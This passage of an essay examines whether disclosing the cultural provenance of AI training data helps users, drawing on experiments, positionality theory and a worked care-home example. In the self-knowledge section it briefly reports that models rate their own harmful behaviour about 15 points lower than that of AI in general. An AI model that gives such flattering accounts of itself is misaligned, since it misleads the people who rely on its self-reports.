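The entry on filters would give the public new information and take fairly little work to produce. A developer already has the pages from before and after filtering, and would only need to count those whose region it can identify. The counts could reveal a problem the developer can fix, such as a language checker that rejects English pages full of Kenyan names.

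Developers could not complete the three unknown entries even if they published everything they have. Web pages seldom include reliable information about who wrote them. The range of views is even harder to determine. If a developer knew that a million pages came from Egypt, it would still have to find out which Egyptians wrote them and how far their opinions differed from those of Egyptians who don't write online.

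## Whether disclosure helps users judge a system

Even a complete data summary would do little for ordinary users unless it helped them decide when to rely on an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer. A useful disclosure would lead people to reject more wrong answers while still accepting right ones, instead of just making them more cautious about all answers.

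### Showing people the training data

The most direct evidence comes from experiments by Cheng Chen, S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State University and a colleague, though these concern race and facial images rather than culture and text.

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a website that supposedly recognised facial expressions. There was no AI behind it, so the researchers could choose what its data and results looked like. Participants first saw a sample of labelled faces, in which either every label was correct or half were wrong. Those who saw accurate labels rated the data about 3 points more credible on a 7-point scale. Next, some participants saw no results, some saw four correct ones, and the rest saw the system get both white faces right and both Black faces wrong.

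Among people who saw no results, those who found the data highly credible rated the system's competence at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for those who found it hardly credible. After biased results, the ratings were 3.7 and 3.5, so credible data no longer made much difference to perceived competence. But it still raised people's emotional trust and their stated willingness to act on the judgements of a system they had just seen fail on Black faces. However, these were questionnaire answers, and people may have put the two mistakes down to bad luck.

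*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports an experiment with 597 people on signs of racial diversity. According to Chen, the researchers varied whether the training data looked diverse, whether the people who labelled it did, whether the results were biased, and whether the system invited feedback. Diversity in either the data or the labellers triggered the representativeness heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging something by how well it fits one's picture of a typical case. This was associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. But a system trained on diverse faces can still misread some of them, and diverse labellers can still make mistakes.

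Chen, Sundar and Eunchae Jang then tested whether people notice skewed data. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) covers three experiments with 769 participants, and Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes them in more detail. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black, so a system could learn to treat race as a sign of mood. In the second, participants could see a set with only white faces. The third compared five sets of faces and had equal numbers of Black and white participants.

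In all three experiments, most participants thought the system treated racial groups equally, and they typically suspected bias only after seeing biased results. Black participants were more likely to notice a problem in the data, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

The experiments suggest two risks in disclosing training data. Most people overlook a skew even when they are shown the skewed data, and signs of diversity can raise trust in a system regardless of how well it works.

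It is uncertain how far these findings apply to culture and text. A written summary can state that 60 per cent of the training text is English, so readers would not have to spot the skew, but they would still have to work out how it might affect an answer about an Egyptian wedding. A phrase like "over 1,000 languages" might reassure people much as diverse faces did, but these experiments didn't test that.

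Errors are probably harder to spot in text. Anyone can see that a system has labelled a smiling face as sad, and seeing such results corrected people's impressions. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar custom usually can't tell that the answer is wrong. People from that culture could, just as Black participants noticed more, but they have less reason to ask.

### Warnings and statements of confidence

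Many chatbots carry a short notice that AI can make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared this notice with fuller warnings about health information in an experiment with 500 Americans. The fuller warnings were a series of cards, each with a risk, an example and an explanation. In one example, which comes close to a cultural caveat, a user mentions planning a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

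The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Cards about health lowered it more than general ones, and explaining how language models work had no clear additional effect. The cards did not improve people's confidence in deciding when to use AI, which averaged 3.97 with the short notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be chance. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but not for companionship. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether the cards changed anyone's behavior.

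A fall in trust doesn't always change behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that links each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 people who tested it trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. A test this small could easily have missed a moderate change.

A disclaimer may also reassure people. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and found that some took disclaimers as a sign of honesty. This is weak evidence, because even people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, not far below the 3.40 for a bold one.

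Statements of confidence are more specific than a general warning. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure medicine. The researchers attached high or low confidence to both right and wrong answers. High confidence raised the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5, about the same increase as when the answer was right. The type of label also had a small effect on trust, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

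Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who understood "confidence" in conflicting ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. The table shows how often participants ended up agreeing with the model.

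| Uncertainty shown for | Model right | Model wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

None of the displays clearly widened the gap, as a helpful one would. The gap was smaller with scores for whole answers, but this may be due to chance. But scores for each word made people agree with the model more often overall. People opened a link on 32 per cent of questions when they saw scores for each step, compared with 56 per cent when they saw no scores, perhaps because the scores made checking seem unnecessary.

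The model generated the uncertainty scores itself. Such scores are often overconfident, so more accurate ones might help. Earlier findings on how to word uncertainty are mixed. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

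### Telling writers about an AI's values

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a cultural disclosure. The study adapted the earlier experiment in which Indians and Americans wrote with suggestions from GPT-4o. Before writing, some of the 149 participants saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family, work and religion are.

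Without the chart, 36 per cent of the finished text came from the AI, compared with 24 per cent in the group that saw the chart before doing anything else related to values. Among Indians, the share was 51 per cent without the chart and 36 per cent in that group. Among Americans, it was 22 and 11 per cent. The essays in that group were also less alike. These are changes in behaviour, which most studies of warnings don't measure.

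But the chart may not have caused the whole drop in reliance. The group without the chart answered a questionnaire about their own values before writing, while the group with the large drop answered it afterwards. A fairer comparison is with people who answered the questionnaire, saw the chart and then wrote. Their reliance was 19 per cent lower among Indians and 11 per cent lower among Americans, but Gao and colleagues do not report this drop as significant, and these essays were more alike than those written without the chart. Adding the participant's own values to the chart did not help either. The main test also treated each person's two essays as if different people had written them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

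The chart didn't show people which suggestions to distrust. Most suggestions were unrelated to the values it showed, and Americans cut their reliance by a larger proportion than Indians did, although GPT-4o's suggestions had fitted American writing better in the earlier experiment. The chart seems to have worked as a general nudge for people to write more themselves. That may be enough for an essay about a favourite festival, where a writer loses little by ignoring a suggestion, but someone asking about funeral customs needs to know whether a particular answer is right.

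### Asking the model about itself

A user could also ask a chatbot where its cultural outlook comes from. It might well reply that it learned mostly from English text and leans towards Western views. This may be true, but the answer was not necessarily derived from the model's own training data.

After pretraining, a model has no record of how many pages came from Kenya or Britain. But its training text includes articles about AI, some of which describe language models as Western and mostly English, and the model can learn this description as it learns any other common statement. Two models trained on the same articles could therefore give the same answer about their training data, even if one otherwise trained mostly on Hindi and the other mostly on English. Developers can also teach a model a standard answer in post-training.

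*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) investigates this problem for statements about consciousness. The researchers counted relevant phrases in two pretraining collections and two sets of post-training data, and tracked the models' behaviour across 66 pretraining checkpoints. They point out that if training undermines a model's claim to be conscious, it also undermines a denial. By the same reasoning, a model's statement that it has no cultural bias is no better evidence than its statement that it leans Western.

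*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. The researchers measured, for example, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and how this varied by subject. Then they asked the model to predict these rates. The table shows the average correlation between different predictions and the model's real behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

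| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
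| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

In nine tests, asking a model about itself never predicted its behaviour better than asking it about AI in general. Models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI in general. Larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no more self-knowledge than smaller ones. Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it predict that behaviour, but also changed the behaviour. None of the tests covered cultural knowledge, though one measured bias between demographic groups.

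Other research is more favourable. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites experiments in which models that had learned an unstated rule could sometimes state it. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) concludes from similar work that models' reports about themselves are not simply made up. A model fine-tuned to give Egyptian answers might therefore be able to report that tendency, but this would not mean it knew what proportion of its trillions of training tokens came from Egypt. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also reports a negative result for models not specially trained to describe themselves.

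A model's unprompted writing may reveal more about its training data than its answers do. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), researchers gave models only the marker that begins a text and sorted what they wrote by type. The share of web-like text correlated at 0.92 with the share of web content in the models' known training data. Finer features of style matched less well. The method might also roughly show which countries the data covers, but this would need testing.

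### Three kinds of message

A chatbot could give someone asking about a wedding gift in Egypt three kinds of information. The figures here are invented.

| Message | Example | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| What the data contained | "0.3% of the training pages came from Egypt." | Whether that is enough |
| How well the model scores for this culture | "It got 60 of 100 questions about Egyptian customs right." | Which answers are wrong |
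| How unsure the model is of this answer | "I'm not sure about this custom." | Whether the doubt is well founded |

The first message is often impossible to write, because developers seldom publish such figures and the European and Californian laws don't require them. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes that the report on Llama 3.1 breaks the data down by broad type but doesn't give each language's share. Even exact figures may predict little about a model's behaviour. Nguyen and Ahmad found that further training on Arabic had not moved AceGPT towards the values Arabs report in surveys, though they asked their questions only in English. Figures about the data are more useful to researchers looking for the cause of a problem than to a user like the wedding guest.

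A score is closer to the evidence that people respond to. In the Penn State experiments, people noticed bias in results more readily than bias in data, and *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research in which observed accuracy influenced people more than stated confidence did. However, reading a score may have less effect than watching a system fail. The score also depends on what the test covers, and a national score can hide regional differences like those in India.

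A score is an average, so it doesn't show which answers are wrong. If a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, a user who knows only the score must check all 100 or accept 40 mistakes. Suppose the model also marks 50 answers as uncertain, and 35 of these are wrong. Checking only those 50 would leave 5 mistakes. But if it marks only 10 answers, 8 of them wrong, 32 mistakes remain among the 90 that look safe. The second case is a serious possibility, since models were often overconfident in the tests of cultural knowledge described earlier.

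Still, models may be better at recognising what they don't know than at describing their training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which larger models' probabilities matched their accuracy fairly well when questions were suitably formatted. It also describes a model with an internal mechanism for recognising whether it knows about something, apparently separate from the one that retrieves facts. A model could therefore have a useful signal that it doesn't know an Egyptian custom, even if it can't report how much Egyptian text it was trained on.

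Explaining why a model is unsure, such as a shortage of Egyptian text, may not help much. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but explaining its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. The wedding guest would probably gain more from a suggestion to ask the hosts' family or check a local source. Researchers could test this by giving each message to people who don't know the custom and counting how many right and wrong answers they accept.

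## The arguments for and against disclosing cultural provenance

Even if a notice doesn't help people spot wrong answers, developers may still owe them an account of where a model's cultural outlook comes from. How much they owe depends partly on whether the model's answers are neutral. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her mother, who can no longer manage alone, should move into a care home. If the reply reflects particular texts, raters and instructions, she has a reason to want to know about them, whereas neutral advice would leave little to disclose.

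### Nowhere, everywhere and somewhere

*Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity* (Cambo and Gergle, 2022) describes a common argument for treating a model as a neutral tool. The argument is that an algorithm follows the same procedure every time, handles far more information than a person can, and has no social life to bias it. At most, this shows that a model is consistent. A program that recommended a care home for every elderly parent would be consistent, but it would still favour one view of what children owe their parents.

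Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a model might have a view from everywhere. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to imagine choosing the rules of society without knowing their own class, race, sex, talents or religion, so that nobody could favour themselves. Critics reply that people can't forget who they are, and that someone who sets aside their race may also set aside what they know about racism. Neuman thinks a language model might approach impartiality by accumulating identities instead of removing them. Its training text includes the arguments of rich and poor, parents and children, but the model has no inheritance to protect or mother to look after.

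Neuman offers this as a hypothesis. A model could also sound fair because it averages the opinions in its training text, repeats the norms of educated English-speaking institutions, or uses phrases that post-training rewarded. To tell these explanations apart, he proposes asking about invented groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, each with a stated income, state of health and level of risk. If the model decides differently when familiar names replace the invented ones under the same circumstances, it is responding to the names. A similar test for the care home question would change the daughter to a son and check whether the advice changes.

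Neuman also admits that the training text is a poor sample of humanity. Affluent and well-connected people write and preserve more of it, and outsiders write many of the descriptions of marginalised groups. The FineWeb collections include both English from Britain and Chichewa from Malawi, but not in equal depth.

Better data would not solve every problem with the view from everywhere. If half of humanity thought that children should take their parents in and half did not, a model with better data would still have to pick a side, find a compromise or describe both views. Each option involves a judgement about how to weigh people's views, and Neuman accepts that no way of weighing them is neutral.

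*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model's answers reflect a particular social and cultural position, which comes from the text developers train it on and the raters, guidelines and instructions that then shape it. The paper describes the model's supposed "everywhere" as a somewhere "that has forgotten its address". It calls this position "positionality" and prefers the term to "bias", because bias is a departure from a standard. Some questions, such as whether a daughter should take her mother in, have no agreed standard.

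This works for questions that have no right answer, but less well for factual mistakes. Telling someone that 40 yuan is a fine sum for a red envelope is an error about a custom, and calling it a position would make it harder to criticise.

### The roots in feminist philosophy

The idea that knowledge depends on the knower's position owes much to feminist standpoint theory, which emerged in the 1970s. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) attacked what she called the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from no particular place. She argued that all seeing depends on a position and an instrument, such as an eye, a microscope or a satellite. When people disclose their position, others can ask what they missed.

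Haraway thought relativism, the view that every position is equally good, was the same trick, because relativists claim to be everywhere at once and so are accountable to nobody. Her objection applies to Neuman's proposal, made nearly four decades later. But Haraway still wanted faithful accounts of a real world, and thought people could build them by joining partial views together. She also warned against romanticising the views of people with less power, which need critical examination too.

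In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) explained why ordinary scientific checks can miss a bias. Researchers notice a value when they disagree about it, so nobody challenges an assumption that the whole community shares, however carefully they follow the rules. Harding's remedy, "strong objectivity", requires researchers to examine themselves and their community as critically as they examine their subject. She wanted them to begin with questions from the lives of people the community has marginalized, though she did not think this guaranteed a better answer.

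Harding takes one of her examples from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Society assigns women most of the work of looking after people's bodies, including those of old people, and the men this frees for other work have trouble seeing it as work at all. Someone who starts from the carer's life will ask who is going to wash the mother and get up for her at night, which a discussion of what children owe their parents can easily leave out.

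Harding's argument is also a reason to be cautious about high agreement among raters. If all of them assume that a daughter will do the caring, they will agree closely and the assumption will pass into the model unnoticed. Hiring more raters with the same background would not reveal it.

### Layers of positionality

Murray-Rust and colleagues call a model's positionality "laminar", meaning that people build it up in layers. The table applies their main layers to the care home question, with invented effects. A system prompt is a company's standing instructions to a model, which users rarely see.

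| Layer | Who shapes it | Possible effect on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus (the training text) | Authors, and the developers who collect and filter their work | More detail about choosing a home than about sharing a house with a parent |
| Tuning | Raters, and the writers of examples and guidelines | Emphasis on the daughter's own wellbeing |
| System prompt | The company that offers the chatbot | Promotion of that company's care services |
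| Application | Designers, and whoever chooses the documents it can search | Advice based only on British rules |
| Conversation | The user | Reassurance, because she mentioned feeling guilty |

At each layer, Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish the makers' position, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour that results. The makers of C4, for instance, meant to remove offensive pages, but their word list removed text in African American English far more often than text in White-aligned English. Later layers can hide earlier ones without erasing them, so a model's usual character may persist under a role a user has asked it to play.

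A statement about the corpus alone can therefore mislead even if every word is true. Llama 2, for example, matched Nigerian opinion better than American opinion until post-training reversed this, and an accurate description of its pretraining text would apply to both versions. The upper layers can also have a large effect. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the context explained about 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers to a political test.

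The way developers use the data also affects the model. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can give extra weight to examples from a minority. Suppose 1 per cent of the examples come from Egypt and the developer counts each of them ten times in training. They then make up 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9 per cent, of the total weight, so the published 1 per cent would greatly understate their influence. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data are neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model.

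We can't tell from the layers alone how much each one contributed to a particular answer. To find out, a researcher would have to change one layer and keep the others fixed, as Urman and colleagues did when they traced koalas to prompt rewriting. It is also unclear who should answer for the result. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that a model can't be an accountable speaker and place accountability in the whole arrangement of people and systems around it. With so many people involved, each can blame the others, so a disclosure would need to name who is responsible for each layer.

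Murray-Rust and colleagues also worry that applying positionality to corporate products may seem wrong, because feminist thinkers used the idea to explain why marginalised people received less credit than they deserved. But they argue that it can also explain why people give these products too much credit.

### Proposals for stating a position

In 2022, Cambo and Gergle defined "model positionality" as a model's social and cultural position in relation to the people who build it, label its data, use it and are affected by it. Their main example was software that detects toxic comments. People disagree about what counts as harassment, often because of their own experience of it, but a program has to classify each comment as harassment or not. They cite Facebook's disclosure that its filter agreed with only 38 per cent of the harassment decisions made by users and human moderators.

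Cambo and Gergle proposed to find a model's position by comparing its decisions with people's. Their "annotator fingerprinting" turns the labels a person or model gives into a profile, which allows comparisons even between people who labelled different comments. "Position mining" then groups similar profiles to reveal widely held views. Developers can label some comments themselves to see which group they are closest to and whether their model is close to the same one. This provides evidence of how a model behaves, which a description of its data can't. But the method was designed for programs that choose among labels, and advice about a mother's care is much harder to reduce to a profile.

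Ludovico Giacomo Conti and Peter Seele made a more direct proposal in 2025. As Murray-Rust and colleagues describe it, programmers would set out their assumptions and political biases in an "AI Positionality Statement", so that users know which inherited biases may skew the results. The proposal is modelled on the positionality statement in social research, in which researchers describe their relation to the people and subject they study. Wonkhe's *positionality statements are relevant for all research* argues that the practice makes researchers consider whose perspectives they have left out and makes normally hidden decisions visible.

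A statement for the chatbot might read, "Our guidelines treat a decision about a parent's care as the adult child's own." The daughter would learn more from this than from any percentage of web pages. However, programmers can report only the assumptions they notice. A team whose members all see the decision this way may never think to mention it, which is Harding's problem, so people from outside the team would have to help write the statement. The statement could also become self-praise. Frontiers of Socio-Legal Studies' *Shrinks, Priests, and Academic Soul-Searching* warns researchers that readers want to learn about the topic and that self-reflection can turn into thinly veiled boasting, and a company's marketing department would face the same temptation.

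### Reasons to disclose

People who act on advice have an interest in knowing where it comes from, even if they can't tell exactly how its origins affected it. Frontiers of Socio-Legal Studies has doubts about self-reflection but still considers it imperative that researchers disclose their funding. A reader can be right to read a sponsored study more carefully without knowing what the sponsor changed.

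The experiments described earlier give little reason to expect that a notice will help ordinary users decide which answers to trust. The argument that disclosure helps people judge when to rely on a system is therefore strongest for those who choose systems on behalf of others. A city council that wants a chatbot for family carers, for example, has time to compare several developers' records and test the weak points it finds in them.

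Disclosure also makes it easier to challenge a system. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, members of different communities discussed where insensitive pictures might have come from. They suspected tourist photographs and humanitarian images that emphasise victimhood, and they noticed American school buses in pictures of other countries. Talking to one another strengthened their suspicions, but only the developer could check them against the data. With a published record of the data's sources, they could have made a specific complaint, although it would achieve little unless somebody had a duty to reply.

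Another reason to disclose provenance is respect for people whom the data leave out. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) object that developers usually settle disagreements between raters by averaging or majority vote, which hides who disagreed and why. They consider this a form of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as sources of knowledge. If no Kenyans rated the answers about Kenya, saying so at least avoids passing off other people's judgements as theirs.

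But such an admission takes little effort, and not every community wants to be included in the data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, builds Māori language models from a collection that the community governs as a treasure. For such a community, respect means control over its language, which a line in a foreign company's report does not provide.

### Objections and replies

A figure such as "0.3 per cent of pages came from Egypt" can seem more precise than it is. Sahu and colleagues warn that their labelling program may label culture less accurately for regions with little web coverage, so the numbers may be least reliable for the people who most need them. They also do not know how much cultural data a model needs, so nobody can say whether 0.3 per cent is too little. The best reply is to publish a range and explain the method. A researcher who reads "between 0.1 and 0.5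 per cent" still learns that Egypt is rare in the data. The alternative is often a vague label of the kind that Zaghouani criticises, such as "culturally aware".

Disclosure by origin may also encourage stereotypes. If a developer reports that 45 per cent of its raters live in Kenya, readers may assume that the model has a Kenyan outlook and that Kenyans share one. Test designers can make a similar assumption. The marking rules for Chinese children in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child safety benchmark, penalise answers that coach a child to defy or directly confront parents, or that assume the child prays. Such rules may suit most families, but they treat a religious child as an exception.

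Arzberger and colleagues share this worry about fixed demographic labels. They asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts, say which parts of their background had mattered for that judgement, and explain why. Workers cited different parts of their identity for different texts, and some acknowledged the limits of their view. A developer could publish such reasons alongside the raters' countries, so that readers would not have to guess the reasons from the countries. But the task took 32 minutes on average and left some workers emotionally exposed, so it would be hard to repeat for tens of thousands of answers.

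Another objection is that disclosure shifts work from the company to the user. A notice about Western views leaves the daughter to find the Western part of the advice and replace it with something better, and the company can point to the notice if she complains. Shen and colleagues compare training data summaries to American food labels. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later stopped random checks. Chatbot users can't inspect training data to check a summary, just as shoppers can't measure the vitamins in their food at home.

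The reply to this objection is that regulators or independent auditors, rather than users, could check the disclosed data. But Shen and colleagues argue that judging whether data are representative would require a large random sample or the full dataset. The objection is strong without that access, which current policies do not require developers to provide.

The last worry is that companies will disclose a fault instead of fixing it. Shen and colleagues discuss "transparency-washing", in which published information gives an illusion of change. A developer could report a shortage of Kenyan raters every year and never hire more. Leaving a fault in place would be hardest to excuse when the fix is easy, such as adjusting a faulty language filter.

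However, a repaired model also needs disclosure. Neuman asks whether a developer that rebalances its data should weight groups by population, by vulnerability, by past exclusion or equally. Each choice favours some groups over others, so the repaired model will also reflect a cultural position. Developers could answer much of the objection by publishing a deadline for each gap they intend to close, so that readers of the next report could check whether they met it.

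### One question, four replies

The daughter writes that her mother can't manage alone, that her brother wants their mother to live with one of them, and that she is thinking about a care home. Here are four ways a chatbot could handle its own cultural outlook. The wording is invented.

| Approach | What the daughter reads |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | "Your own health matters too. Start by visiting two or three homes nearby." |
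| Standing notice | The same advice, below a line reading "This assistant learned mostly from English text and may reflect Western views." |
| Caveat in the answer | The same advice, then "I have treated this as your decision. In some families, everyone decides together." |
| Question about the family | "What does your mother want? What do you and your brother expect of each other, and who would do the daily care?" |

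Without disclosure, the advice may still be good, but it presents one view of the decision as common sense. The daughter loses nothing if her family shares that view, but if they don't, she may take the reply as an impartial judgment that her brother is being unreasonable.

The standing notice is accurate, but it would appear above any answer and doesn't mention the assumption that matters here, which is that the choice belongs to the daughter. The caveat states this next to the relevant advice, so she can reject the assumption and still follow the suggestion to visit a few homes.

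A badly written caveat could make matters worse. If the daughter had mentioned that her family was Chinese, the chatbot might have added that Chinese children are expected to look after their parents. *CCBENCH* (2026), a test that uses health questions, includes a norm in which a Chinese person involves the family and may leave the final decision to a senior member. A chatbot can reasonably consider that possibility but shouldn't assume it. In *Unpacking Cultural Perceptions of Future Elder Care through Design Fiction* (2022), people responded differently to the idea of buying a robot to care for their parents. One man thought that children should provide the care themselves. Another respondent expected their parents to pretend to like the robot so as not to feel like a burden, and a third would consider anything that improved their parents' lives.

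Asking the daughter about her family avoids guessing from nationality. She can answer from experience, unlike the guest at the Egyptian wedding, who doesn't know the custom. But questions take time, so if a hospital is sending the mother home tomorrow, the chatbot should first explain how to arrange help for the next few days. It will also need to know which country the mother lives in, since the available services depend on it.

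Family expectations can also be unfair. Everyone may expect the daughter to give up her job because she is the daughter, and a chatbot that adopted this expectation would help the others overrule her. The reply should therefore include the question about daily care. The mother's wishes matter too, and she isn't part of the conversation. Neuman warns governments that asking a model what a community thinks is no substitute for consulting it, and the same applies to a parent. The chatbot can suggest that the daughter ask her mother what she wants, and help her prepare for a difficult talk.

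A model's training also affects which questions it asks. One tuned mainly on advice for individuals might ask about cost and safety but never about the brother or the family's religion. The daughter would be unlikely to notice the omission. An auditor could detect it by describing many different families to the chatbot and recording its questions. *CultureConverse* (2026) offers a starting point, with simulated conversations about medical decisions in which family, clinicians and beliefs conflict. If the chatbot never asked about the brother, the auditor would need the developer's guidelines and information about its raters to find out why.
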